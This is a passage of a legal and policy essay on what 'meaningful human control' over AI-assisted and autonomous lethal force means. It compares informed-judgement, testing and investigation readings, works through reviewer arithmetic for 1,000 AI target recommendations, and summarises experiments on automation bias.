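# Why "meaningful human control" over lethal force is ambiguous: informed judgement, testing and investigation

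## The phrase, the steps of an attack and the three readings

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people keep real control over the use of force when machines help to find, choose or attack targets. Article 36, a British campaign group that works on the law of weapons, first pressed for it in 2013, and the phrase soon spread to diplomats, military lawyers and officers. States debate it mostly in Geneva, where a Group of Governmental Experts discusses autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. At the Group's session in March 2026, more than 70 states supported a binding standard of "meaningful human control" or a close variant, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. These states agree much more on the wording than on what it requires.

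An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that can identify, select and engage a target without a person intervening in those steps. A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions to a person, who formally decides. The campaigners of 2013 were worried about autonomous weapons. Decision-support systems drew wide attention later, after reports that Israel had used them in Gaza and that both sides had used them in the war in Ukraine.

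### From finding a target to assessing the damage

American doctrine divides an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The US Department of Defense's *JP 3-60* (2018), a targeting manual for all the services, describes them in detail. Suppose a headquarters is looking for a lorry carrying rockets.

In the "find" step a sensor picks up a vehicle, and analysts decide whether it deserves a closer look. In the "fix" step they turn more sensors on it, locate it precisely and identify it from what they can observe. Then they "track" it. In the "target" step staff check that the vehicle meets the commander's criteria and that the law of war and the rules of engagement permit an attack. They estimate the harm to people and buildings nearby and choose a weapon, and someone with the authority approves or refuses the strike. In the "engage" step the crew receives the order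 and fires, checking the identification throughout in case the scene changes. In the "assess" step staff work out whether the weapon hit, what it damaged and whether to strike again.

The legal check comes in the fourth step, before anyone fires. For a target that planners chose days ahead, most of the work is already done and the six steps confirm it. The manual also rules out deciding on a casualty estimate alone when a strike may harm civilians.

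Militaries can use decision-support software at nearly every step of an attack. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, examined autonomous weapons and decision-support software in a simpler cycle of four phases: setting goals, identifying targets, executing the mission and assessing the result. They found little sign that such software yet helps to set goals. In the later phases, it can nominate people as targets because their daily movements resemble those of known suspects, or alert an operator when a chosen person reaches a given place, as Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly does. It can also suggest a munition or estimate the damage from images.

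An autonomous weapon is used only once the mission is under way, but it changes the order of events. A commander who sends one out after rocket lorries approves an attack on a type of object, and the weapon's sensors and software later select the particular lorry. Staff must therefore finish their legal check before they know what the weapon will hit. If it mistakes a school bus for a rocket lorry, it strikes the bus unless something stops it. A decision-support system can make the same mistake, but that causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

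One machine can fall into both categories. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator fires at a target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system fires by itself. Blanchard and Bruun point out that its category at a given time depends on the setting and the orders.

People in this field often describe the human role as being in, on or out of the "loop". A person is *in* the loop if the weapon cannot fire until that person authorises the engagement, as with the Patriot in manual mode. A person is *on* the loop if the system engages targets by itself while the person watches and can stop it. Many ships and bases have missile defences that work this way, because a human may not have time to react. A person is *out of* the loop if nobody can intervene once the system is active. Some artillery shells already come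 close to this. A commander picks the area, and after launch the shell uses its sensors to search there for the heat signature of a combat vehicle and strikes the first match.

These labels describe a person's place in the decision process and whether the person can act, but not whether the person is informed. Every decision-support system has someone in the loop by definition, whether that person reviews carefully or approves everything unread, so the labels do not distinguish good practice from bad in the use of these systems.

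The same rules of international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) apply to an attack whatever machine is used. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attackers expect harm to civilians that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

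None of these is easy to reduce to a measurement. A civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting, for example, loses protection only while doing so. Opinio Juris' *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026) uses this case to argue that software which only informs a decision can undermine legal judgement as much as a weapon that carries one out.

### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" began as a complaint about British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But a doctrine note issued by his ministry in 2011 described it as "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports a target to one that fires based on its own sensors. The note added that this would be "entirely legal" if the system could be shown to assess the legal principles properly.

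Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), published that April, set the two statements side by side. If both could be British policy, then "human control" might mean no more than that a person had set the mission's parameters at some point, and the group thought that plainly insufficient. It asked the government to commit itself to meaningful human control "over individual attacks", and it listed what this requires at a minimum:

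- information: the operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the reason why a particular object came up as a target, the aim of the mission and the effects of the weapon;
- action: a person takes a positive step to start the attack;
- accountability: those who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

The words "individual attacks" matter as much as the list. Article 36 accepted that one attack may cover several objects, but held that control stops being meaningful once a machine moves through a series of attacks that each call for fresh thought about the target and its surroundings. The group based this position on its view of the law. The ministry had treated proportionality as a hard problem for software to solve. Article 36 replied that no formula fixes the point at which civilian harm becomes excessive, and that somebody has to make a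 moral judgement each time.

A year later, the UN's institute for disarmament research (UNIDIR) published *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, which credited Article 36 with coining the term and noted that campaigners and some states had taken it up.

### The parts of one requirement

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, the American analysts Horowitz and Scharre (2015) tried to set out what the phrase should mean, starting from weapons that armies already used without controversy. They borrowed a thought experiment about a person in a room who presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on. If each press fires a weapon, the person fires it but has no meaningful control over it. A fighter pilot who launches a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range also knows of the target only through signals from machines, and may have only seconds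 to act. In their view, the pilot does have control, because he or she combines those signals with knowledge of the weapon, the possible targets and the situation to judge whether the engagement is lawful.

From such cases they drew three components of meaningful human control. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, operators have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully. Third, the weapon has been properly designed and tested, and its operators properly trained, so that they can control it effectively.

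The next year, Article 36 (2016) gave a longer list in a background paper for diplomats. It named four elements: technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent; accurate information for the user on the outcome sought, the technology and the context; timely human judgement and action, with a chance to intervene in time; and accountability to a certain standard. Roff and Moyes wrote *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* for the same meeting in April 2016. They arranged the elements chronologically, and argued that control needs mechanisms that work before, during and after the use of force, and that the elements together add up to control.

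Sorted by time, the lists look like this.

| Source | Before deployment | When someone decides to attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36, April 2013 | nothing separate | information; positive action | accountability |
| Horowitz and Scharre, 2015 | design, testing and training | informed, conscious decision; enough information to act lawfully | nothing separate |
| Article 36, April 2016 | predictable, reliable, transparent technology | accurate information; timely judgement, action and intervention | accountability |

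Only the middle column has an entry in every row. The original list includes testing only so far as the user must know the weapon's effects. Horowitz and Scharre took accountability very seriously, but they did not make it a component because they saw it as following from conscious, sufficiently informed decisions. Roff and Moyes offered one reason to count something that happens after a strike as control over force, odd as that may seem: people who know they will face consequences behave differently beforehand.

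They did not think that control in one period could replace control in another. On their account, the layers before and after the attack exist to support control over the attack itself, and a general's approval of the campaign is not enough to meet the requirement.

Later writers have put more weight on the stages before an attack. A contributor to Just Security wrote that control "starts with the code". Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar, found fault with each item on the 2013 list in the Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* She argued that the law already requires the information, that requiring a positive action before every attack would sacrifice the speed that makes autonomy worth having, and that accountability comes too late to affect how the system behaves. She wanted more attention to design and to the planning of operations, but did not claim that control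 belongs to any single stage. Masoud Zamani, in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), went further. He judged that the phrase works better as a framework for legal reviews and design rules than as a standard for the battlefield, where it may not hold up.

Trabucco's objection to accountability is the weakest of her three. It holds for the strike that has just happened, but not for the next one if somebody uses what they learned to change the system or the orders.

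### Vague and ambiguous

The phrase "meaningful human control" is both vague and ambiguous, though people who dislike it usually just call it vague. A word is vague if it has borderline cases along some scale, as "tall" does, and ambiguous if it has more than one meaning, as "bank" does. We can settle whether a man counts as tall by measuring him and agreeing on a cut-off, but no measurement will settle whether "bank" means the side of a river or a place that keeps money.

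The phrase's ambiguity and vagueness were both visible from the start. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memorandum for delegates, asked what the nature of human control over an autonomous weapon is, which is a question about ambiguity, and at what point that control ceases to be meaningful, which is a question about vagueness. It also asked how far computer programming can itself operate as a form of human control. People still disagree about that, and the answer determines whether an engineer who never sees the battlefield can be one of the people in control.

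Vagueness shows up in disputes about degree. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts critical of such weapons, proposed that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area". Horowitz and Scharre objected that commanders have lacked this since at least the catapult, and preferred Article 36's word "adequate". Both sides meant what a person knows when attacking, but they disagreed about how much knowledge is needed. A similar question arises when a commander treats a group of armoured vehicles as the object of one attack. Article 36 thought this reasonable if the vehicles are in a bounded area that the commander knows about, but asked what happens as they spread out over ground the commander knows less and less about. At some distance the legal assessment becomes unreasonable, but the law doesn't specify that distance.

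The phrase is ambiguous, and people dispute what should be controlled, by whom and when. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) uses it to mean control over the selection and engagement of targets. Horowitz and Scharre noted that a commander who sets the rules of engagement, a commander who orders a particular attack and a designer who shapes the weapon could each claim to exercise meaningful human control, and they left the choice among these levels open. Heather Roff, who had helped develop the concept, later complained that it had come to mean physical control over a weapon. According to Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare*, she had in mind something closer to processes, rules and institutions.

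In Trabucco's opening scenario, a drone of the near future detects enemy fighters in a vehicle, predicts that they will reach a residential area in fifteen seconds, and requests permission to strike. The operator is still thinking when the drone fires with one second left, killing six noncombatants. The operator did not have control, but a planner had authorised the drone to strike in remote areas, and developers had set the bounds of its behaviour. The question of whether a human had control could be about any of these people, and more detail about the fifteen seconds would not settle which.

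Article 36 defended the word "meaningful" against critics by arguing that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would leave just as much open, and that "meaningful" merely marks where states still have to define the control they want. This is a fair defence of the adjective, but the word "control" poses a deeper difficulty.

Setting a number would not remove the ambiguity. If states agreed on a minimum of five minutes of human attention for every target, that would end the vagueness only for those who already believe that control means a person looking at each target. An engineer who believes that control means knowing how the system behaves would ask for a different number, perhaps a maximum rate of false identifications in trials. A military lawyer who cares most about what happens afterwards might ask that investigators examine, within sixty days, every strike that killed a civilian.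 These thresholds are all exact, but they apply to different things, so making one stricter would not bring it closer to the others.

### The three readings

The rest of the argument needs a fixed name and an exact statement for each meaning.

- **The informed-judgement reading (during the attack, before force is used):** people have meaningful human control over a strike only if a person with enough information, time and authority weighs that case before anyone or anything uses force.
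- **The testing reading (before deployment):** people have meaningful human control over a strike if they have tested and understood the system well enough before deployment to predict and limit what it does.
- **The investigation reading (after the strike):** people have meaningful human control over strikes if they can reconstruct them afterwards, hold those responsible to account and correct the system.

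The "only if" in the first statement and the "if" in the other two are deliberate. Someone who treats all three conditions as necessary has many duties but no conflict to resolve, and this is roughly the position of the 2016 papers. The readings conflict when someone treats one of them as sufficient. For example, a ministry may argue that it doesn't need an officer to study each target because it has tested the software thoroughly. Under the informed-judgement reading, testing cannot fulfil that duty.

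Many texts shift between the readings instead of using one consistently. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, an essay from the Canadian think tank CIGI, extends accountability from the choice of training data through testing and operational use to review after the strike. This is hard to fault as a list of good practices, but it doesn't help a commander who has time for only some of them.

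### A thousand recommendations

A hypothetical case helps to compare the three readings. An AI system sends a headquarters 1,000 target recommendations in 24 hours. Of these targets, 100 should not be struck, for example because the man in the car is a civilian or a family has moved into the building since the last image. A thorough examination of each file and of fresh intelligence would reveal which ones. Nothing on the screen distinguishes them from the rest, and nobody in the headquarters knows at the time how many there are.

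A single officer who handled the recommendations one at a time, without sleep, would have about 86 seconds for each. Ten officers on duty at all hours could give each one a little over 14 minutes, if they did nothing else. The shorter figure is close to one in The Cove's *The Standard We Have Not Yet Chosen*, on an Australian Army website, which describes a commander who must answer for AI-derived recommendations on "a clock that closes in ninety seconds". Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) warns that at a high enough tempo, people may lose the practical capacity to verify targets independently.

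It would be hard to tell from the totals alone who was in control. Officers who approved all 1,000 recommendations would be right 900 times and would order 100 strikes that should not happen. Officers who rejected 100 recommendations at random would, on average, stop 10 of those strikes, allow the other 90 and give up 90 legitimate targets. Officers who identified the 100 bad recommendations and rejected only those would stop all 100 strikes. In the last two cases, the headquarters would report the same totals at the end of the day, with 1,000 recommendations received and 900 approved.

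## Control as informed judgement before a strike

Under the informed-judgement reading, only the officers who identified the 100 bad recommendations were in control. To distinguish them from officers who rejected 100 at random, an inspector would have to ask what they knew about each target, how long they had to decide, and whether rejecting a recommendation would have stopped the strike.

### What the reviewer needs

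To make an informed judgement, the reviewer needs relevant information from more than one source, time to use it, the competence to make sense of it and the authority to refuse the strike. The refusal must also take effect in time to stop it.

The demand for information comes from the rule of precautions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a neutral humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict and helps states develop it. According to its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), commanders must base their decisions on information from all sources reasonably available to them. They must keep that information up to date until launch and, where feasible, continue collecting it during the attack. A second source matters because an officer who looks again at the image the software used will often repeat the software's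 mistake. If a family moved into the building the day after a satellite photographed it, five minutes of live video might reveal them, but an hour spent studying the photograph would not.

To be competent, the reviewer has to know what makes a person or a building a lawful target and how this particular system tends to go wrong. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, from April 2025, recommends that interface designers show how inputs lead to outputs and how old the underlying data are, let users challenge a result, and avoid giving users so much information that they stop engaging with any of it.

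A captain who may only forward files has no authority to refuse, and one whose commander expects 900 approvals a day has none in practice. Authority to refuse also does little good if the refusal comes too late. In Lena Trabucco's scenario, the drone fires while its operator is still thinking, so silence counts as approval. A reviewer has much more control when the system fires only after explicit approval than when it fires unless the reviewer objects.

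In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute defines "meaningful human deliberation" as an operator's capacity to assess and compare the courses of action that an AI system proposes. The operator must do this under uncertainty, with enough time and enough awareness of the system's limits for "reflective judgment rather than passive acceptance". Drinkall treats this deliberation as necessary but not sufficient for meaningful human control.

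He wrote the definition for software that drafts alternative plans for a commander, so it mentions comparing them. Someone reviewing a single target also has alternatives to compare, such as waiting an hour, using a smaller weapon or not striking at all, but may have to think of them unprompted.

The definition requires only the capacity to deliberate, so an officer with time and training who approves every file unread still meets it. Under the informed-judgement reading, the officer must actually deliberate before approving a file.

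Drinkall lists several pressures that weaken deliberation. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Another is the shorter decision cycle that the software makes possible, which leaves little time for slow, analytical thinking. A third is specific to language models, which write fluent reasons for whatever they recommend. This is a problem for the information condition because a well-written justification can look like independent support for a recommendation when the same model produced both.

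### The legal argument

The main argument for requiring all this has three premises.

1. The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions call for an evaluation of each case.
2. Only people can make that evaluation.
3. Someone who approves a strike without deliberating has not evaluated it.

If all three hold, then nobody has evaluated a strike as the law requires unless someone deliberated on it, however good the software was.

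The first premise is easiest to defend when the target is a person. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He keeps his protection from attack if he means to sell them for himself, but if he is helping the enemy, he loses it for as long as he takes part in the hostilities. A camera would record the same theft either way. To a sensor, a soldier who puts down his rifle and raises his hands may look much like one who is about to shoulder it. States also disagree about what a white flag means, with Belgium and France treating it as surrender and Canada and the United States as a request to talk.

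The legal status of objects can be just as changeable. A civilian lorry that an army borrows to carry troops is a lawful target only while it is used that way. The proportionality assessment changes too, because destroying identical objects can bring very different military advantages at different points in a war.

The ICRC accepts that tanks, military radars and warships are military objectives "by nature", and that their status is fairly stable between when someone activates a weapon and when it fires. It would allow autonomous weapons to attack such objects, within tight operating limits and away from civilians. So although the ICRC argues for human judgement, it does not ask for a person to look at every target.

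This concession also helps answer the common complaint that the standard would forbid defences that must respond in seconds. An officer has no time to study each missile about to hit a ship, but there is little to study because an incoming missile is never a civilian. Militaries also mostly use these defences where civilians are absent, with an operator on the loop. The questions that need judgement (what else is flying nearby, how long the system should stay on) arise when someone switches the system on. In the ICRC's view, which not all lawyers share, each strike by an autonomous weapon is an attack that begins when someone activates the weapon. That person must therefore be satisfied that every strike the weapon could make will be lawful, whatever triggers it.

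That saves the ship, but it brings the informed-judgement reading closer to the testing reading. One judgement now covers many strikes, and the officer can make it only by knowing how the weapon behaves, which the testing reading also requires. The informed-judgement reading still adds that somebody must apply that knowledge to this stretch of sea on this afternoon. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, an article on a site for military professionals, insists on this requirement. It argues that human input at earlier stages cannot substitute for the user's control during a specific attack, and that systems may have to run at human speed to allow it.

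The ship has to respond before the missile arrives, but the headquarters with 1,000 recommendations does not have that excuse. Most of the men, vehicles and buildings on its list do not require such a quick decision, and the headquarters chose to work at that pace. According to the ICRC, using an autonomous weapon does not excuse a commander from precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. The same reasoning seems to apply to software that recommends targets faster than anyone can check them. "Feasible" takes in military considerations as well as humanitarian ones, so an officer may well have to decide in a minute when a rocket lorry is about to fire, but it is hard to see how that exception could cover the whole day's list.

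### Why a person, and why deliberation

"Only people can make that evaluation" could be a claim about the law or about what machines are able to do.

As a claim about the law, it is well supported. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions addresses its precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Drinkall quotes the international lawyer Marco Sassòli as saying that "only human beings are addressees of International Humanitarian Law". Better software would not change that. But this establishes only who must answer for the decision. A ministry can reply that its commander does answer for it, because he adopted the machine's output as his own judgement.

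The claim about ability is more likely to become outdated. According to the Asser Institute (2023), a research centre for international law in The Hague, the legal scholar Taylor Woodcock concluded that decision-support systems currently lack the capacity for the contextual, value-laden judgements that proportionality requires. The ICRC, like Article 36, objects that nobody can reduce the legal tests to a formula. This objection is strongest against a weapon that matches a shape or a heat signature to a fixed profile. A large language model doesn't need anyone to write out such a formula, and it can process pages of context and produce arguments on both sides. Experiments would have to show whether it judges proportionality as well as a trained officer, and a conclusion from 2023 can't settle this for the models of 2026. The legal claim is a more lasting basis for the informed-judgement reading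 because it doesn't depend on what the software can do.

The legal claim then needs the third premise to answer the ministry. The ICRC describes someone who launches an attack solely on a system's output as "a human rubber stamp". That person should have assessed whether the attack was lawful using all the information reasonably available, of which the output was only one part. A rubber stamp is not a judgement because the answer would have been the same if the file had been bad. Officers who approve all 1,000 recommendations would have approved anything, so all their accuracy came from the software.

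Commanders can object that they have always approved strikes based on information they couldn't check. A general who approves a strike has usually not studied the images or met the informant. The estimate of civilian casualties may also come from a computer, as the ICRC says it already does in some states. The ICRC does not object to a commander using that estimate as one source of information, and it thinks careful use of AI may even help to spare civilians, for example by collecting evidence of where they are. But it holds that a system's outputs may only inform a legal determination and must not replace it.

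The comparison with staff work holds only if the staff weighed the case. An analyst may have doubted the image, or a lawyer may have asked about the school next door. They share in the judgement, and the general can ask either of them to explain their concerns. If software takes over both jobs, the general approves a strike that nobody has judged. The informed-judgement reading therefore requires somebody in the chain, with the power to stop the strike, to look at the evidence on this target, but commanders need not redo their staff's work.

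Even so, a system meant to inform an officer's judgement can easily displace it. Suppose the screen reads "combatant, 92%". Formally that is information, but an officer who accepts it has also answered the question of distinction, which is whether the target is a combatant or a civilian. An officer who sees only the label has no grounds for accepting or refusing it, while one who can also see that it rests on a three-week-old phone record has a reason to disagree.

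### Dignity

If software came to make fewer mistakes than officers do, part of the legal argument would weaken, but many people would still object to letting it decide whom to kill. Their objection is about dignity, and Drinkall separates it into two claims. The status claim is that nobody may treat persons as mere objects in a calculation. The agency claim is that decisions affecting fundamental rights must come from human deliberation for which someone is accountable.

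The status claim is hard to reconcile with how armies already behave. Drinkall describes an American practice in which planners estimate how many civilians a strike would kill. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the secretary of defence or the president must approve the strike. Humans run this whole process, but it still counts people as part of a calculation. If counting people makes software objectionable under the status claim, it makes much ordinary military planning objectionable too.

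The agency claim is stronger because it concerns who decides, not whether anyone counts. Drinkall cites writers including Bonnie Docherty, a researcher at Human Rights Watch, for this claim. On this view, the man in the car is owed a decision by somebody who could have spared him and can be asked why they didn't.

The agency claim is harder to defend, though, if officers at one headquarters deliberate over every target and kill 20 people by mistake, while software at another decides alone and kills five by mistake. A defender has to say that the first arrangement may still be better, or at least that 15 more deaths do not settle the matter. Some will accept this, and others will object that it ignores what those 15 people would have wanted. Evidence about error rates will not resolve the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what counts as a reason.

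The dignity argument is also narrower than the legal one. It does not apply to attacks on a missile or an empty radar station, which helps explain why humanitarian organisations concentrate on weapons that target people. The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons of that kind, partly for legal reasons and partly because it finds them ethically unacceptable. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, warned in August 2026 that autonomous targeting has brought humanity "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

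Campaigners put more weight on dehumanisation. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom told the UN in a submission that decisions on force need human emotion as well as analysis and judgement (WILPF, 2025). Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, lists "digital dehumanisation" among its issues, meaning reducing people to data that machines then act on.

These organisations all want new law, but they do not all ask for human judgement at the same point. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* (2026) covers decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons, and says AI should support human decisions and not "impair or replace" them. In its 2016 paper, Human Rights Watch wanted human control over both the selection and the engagement of targets. An officer who approves names from a list that software compiled controls the engagement. It is open to dispute whether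 he also controls the selection, and therefore whether the headquarters with 1,000 recommendations meets that standard. In September, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the text from the Geneva talks a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, but in November states failed to agree on a clear mandate to begin.

### How many reviewers a thousand targets need

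The conditions have a price in people, and simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of it. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the number of reviewers who must be on duty at any moment is

reviewers on duty = targets per day × minutes per review ÷ 1,440.

If there are 1,000 targets a day, three reviewers on duty around the clock can spend an average of 4.3 minutes on each. Spending 30 minutes on each would require about 21 reviewers on duty at all times, or 63 officers working eight-hour shifts, not counting cover for illness and leave. One person spending 20 seconds on each target could approve all 1,000 in 5.6 hours.

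A headquarters with three reviewers could also insist on 30 minutes per target, and its reviewers would then get through 144 targets that day. The informed-judgement reading would rule out the other 856 strikes, of which about 770 on average would have been legitimate. An army at war will be reluctant to give those up, and some of the rockets it fails to destroy may hit its own side's civilians.

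On the other side of the ledger are the wrong strikes. If 100 of the 1,000 targets are bad, and the headquarters strikes everything that its reviewers approve, then

wrong strikes = 100 × (1 − share of errors caught).

Reviewers who catch 20% of the errors leave 80 wrong strikes, and reviewers who catch 80% leave 20. (Wary reviewers will also turn down some good targets. If they refuse one in ten of those, the headquarters loses 90 legitimate strikes.)

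The second formula does not include review time. More time helps only so far as it raises the share of errors caught, and it may not do so by itself. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers catch 20% of errors in 4.3 minutes and 80% in 30. Going from three reviewers on duty to 21 then takes 432 extra hours of work a day and prevents 60 wrong strikes. That is 7.2 hours per strike prevented, less than one officer's shift, which seems worthwhile. But if the reviewers see only what the software saw, they might still catch 20% after half an hour, and the extra hours would prevent no more wrong strikes. In that case the money should go on a second source of information.

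On this reading, control depends on whether officers exercise informed judgement, not on how many errors they catch. Officers who weigh a case properly and still get it wrong have made a mistake while in control. A flawless machine that nobody reviews would make no wrong strikes, but nobody would control it. People who care mainly about the number of wrong strikes have a reason to want informed judgement only where reviewers actually catch errors.

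A headquarters can't calculate its catch rate from its approvals, but it could measure the rate by adding files with known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewers refuse. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, by inserting fake images of weapons into luggage scans. Laboratory experiments on automation bias, and accounts of how officers approved targets in Gaza, give some idea of what the result might be.

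## What experiments and incidents show about human review

Researchers test how well people catch a machine's mistakes by giving them a task with a known answer. Each participant answers, sees what the machine recommends and may then change the answer. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and refusing right advice is under-reliance. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a test has to count both. An officer who refused every recommendation would catch every error but also stop every legitimate strike.

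In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023; journal version 2024) tried this on a military task with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided ten times whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail, with 10 seconds to look in the easier rounds and 7 in the harder ones. They then received an identification, right or wrong at random, from a teammate that the instructions called either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice.

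Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice, with a 25% chance, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Switching after AI advice rose by about 3.5 percentage points in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined less time with a worse view and always came last, so the study does not isolate the effect of the time limit. Switching was also not always a mistake, because much of the advice was right.

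Holbrook, Holman and colleagues found much more deference in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants saw eight aerial images in succession, each for 0.65 seconds and each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and participants then decided whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, 135 people in a laboratory reversed their identification 58% of the time, and 423 people online did so 67% of the time. In the laboratory, accuracy fell from 72% for first answers to 54% for final answers after the robot disagreed. Online, it fell from 65% to 41%.

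These participants had unlimited time with the last image, but extra time helped little because the symbol was gone. In the easier aircraft rounds, people could check the picture against a guide. This probably explains much of the difference between the two results, though the tasks differed in other ways too. Holbrook and colleagues did not try to copy military targeting, and their robot's advice was no more accurate than chance. Their result shows how people behave when they have little to go on except a robot's confident advice.

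### Time limits

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, varied viewing time separately. They asked 129 people whether two photographs showed the same person and removed the photographs after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants answered, saw the verdict of a simulated facial-recognition system and answered again. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

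People changed their answer in 17.7% of trials after a 2-second look and in 14.8% after a 10-second look. Most of these changes were improvements, because the system was usually right. When the system was wrong, accuracy fell by 44% of its starting level after 2 seconds, 45% after 5 and 31% after 10. The differences between time limits were not statistically significant, and each participant saw only two system errors at each limit. An earlier version of the experiment with easier photographs found no significant effects of this kind. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that people let errors through, but only weak evidence that eight more seconds would help.

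A smaller experiment on a medical task suggests the same. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how far 28 participants moved towards an AI system's advice on pathology images, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. The average was 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it, a modest rise. The measure does not distinguish good advice from bad.

Time pressure can also change people's goals. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study based on people's own accounts of working with AI tools, participants in a hurry cared more about finishing than about how the tool had reached its output. Some kept prompting and reading without thinking much about the content. An inspector would therefore struggle to establish from a log of clicks that an officer weighed a target.

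### Workload and fatigue

These experiments provide less evidence about workload. The Australian and American armies would want to know whether reviewers give the two-hundredth file the same attention as the first, but a session with volunteers rarely resembles a night shift. The closest evidence comes from a study of undersea threat detection, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, in which software pointed operators to possible targets. The cues did not improve performance when people were alert, and detection with the cues did not get worse when people were tired. But tired people were more confident in their false alarms. A headquarters that asks reviewers to flag cases they feel unsure about may therefore miss some mistakes late in a shift.

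### Training and experience

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin repeated the aircraft experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had been to university. Across all trials in the easier rounds, including those in which the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. For trials in which the AI was wrong, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task.

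The cadets also made better use of what they knew about the adviser. They switched in 8.5% of trials when they were told it had been tested extensively, and in 4.6% when they were told it was still being tested. The young civilians switched about equally often either way.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants trained officers to review targets, but it does not prove that training made the difference. People were not randomly assigned to West Point. The cadets took part in 2025, three years after the civilians, and all attended one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. The experiment also tested only whether people would follow a wrong suggestion, not whether they would notice something the software had failed to flag.

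Experienced doctors did worse than the cadets. A review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly and very experienced readers 82%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to about 20% and 46%.

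The ten correct suggestions at the start may matter as much as the readers' skill. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. If that holds in a headquarters, better software could make officers worse at catching its remaining errors, because an officer who has seen 200 good recommendations in a row reasonably expects another.

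### Displayed confidence and explanations

One common proposal is to show reviewers the system's confidence level and the reasons for its recommendation. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) tested both in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. They had 131 students choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds per choice. The students received recommendations that were wrong a quarter of the time. In half of the missions, the recommender displayed a fuller explanation, with each vehicle's score and the conditions included in the assessment, so a student who looked closely could see, for example, that rain had been left out.

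With the fuller explanation, students accepted about 91% of the correct recommendations, up from 86%, and rejected 73% of the wrong ones, essentially unchanged from 72%. They also decided about a second faster and felt their workload was lighter. The explanation improved their overall performance, but almost all of the gain came from accepting more of the correct recommendations.

Showing the recommender's confidence brought no overall benefit. About half of the students saw recommendations labelled "highly" or "somewhat" confident, of which 90% and 60% respectively were correct. These students rejected 74% of the wrong recommendations labelled "somewhat" confident but only 64% of those labelled "highly" confident. It is reasonable to trust the more accurate recommendations more, but confident mistakes then get less scrutiny. An officer who sees "combatant, 92%" may check that file least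 carefully even when the classification is wrong.

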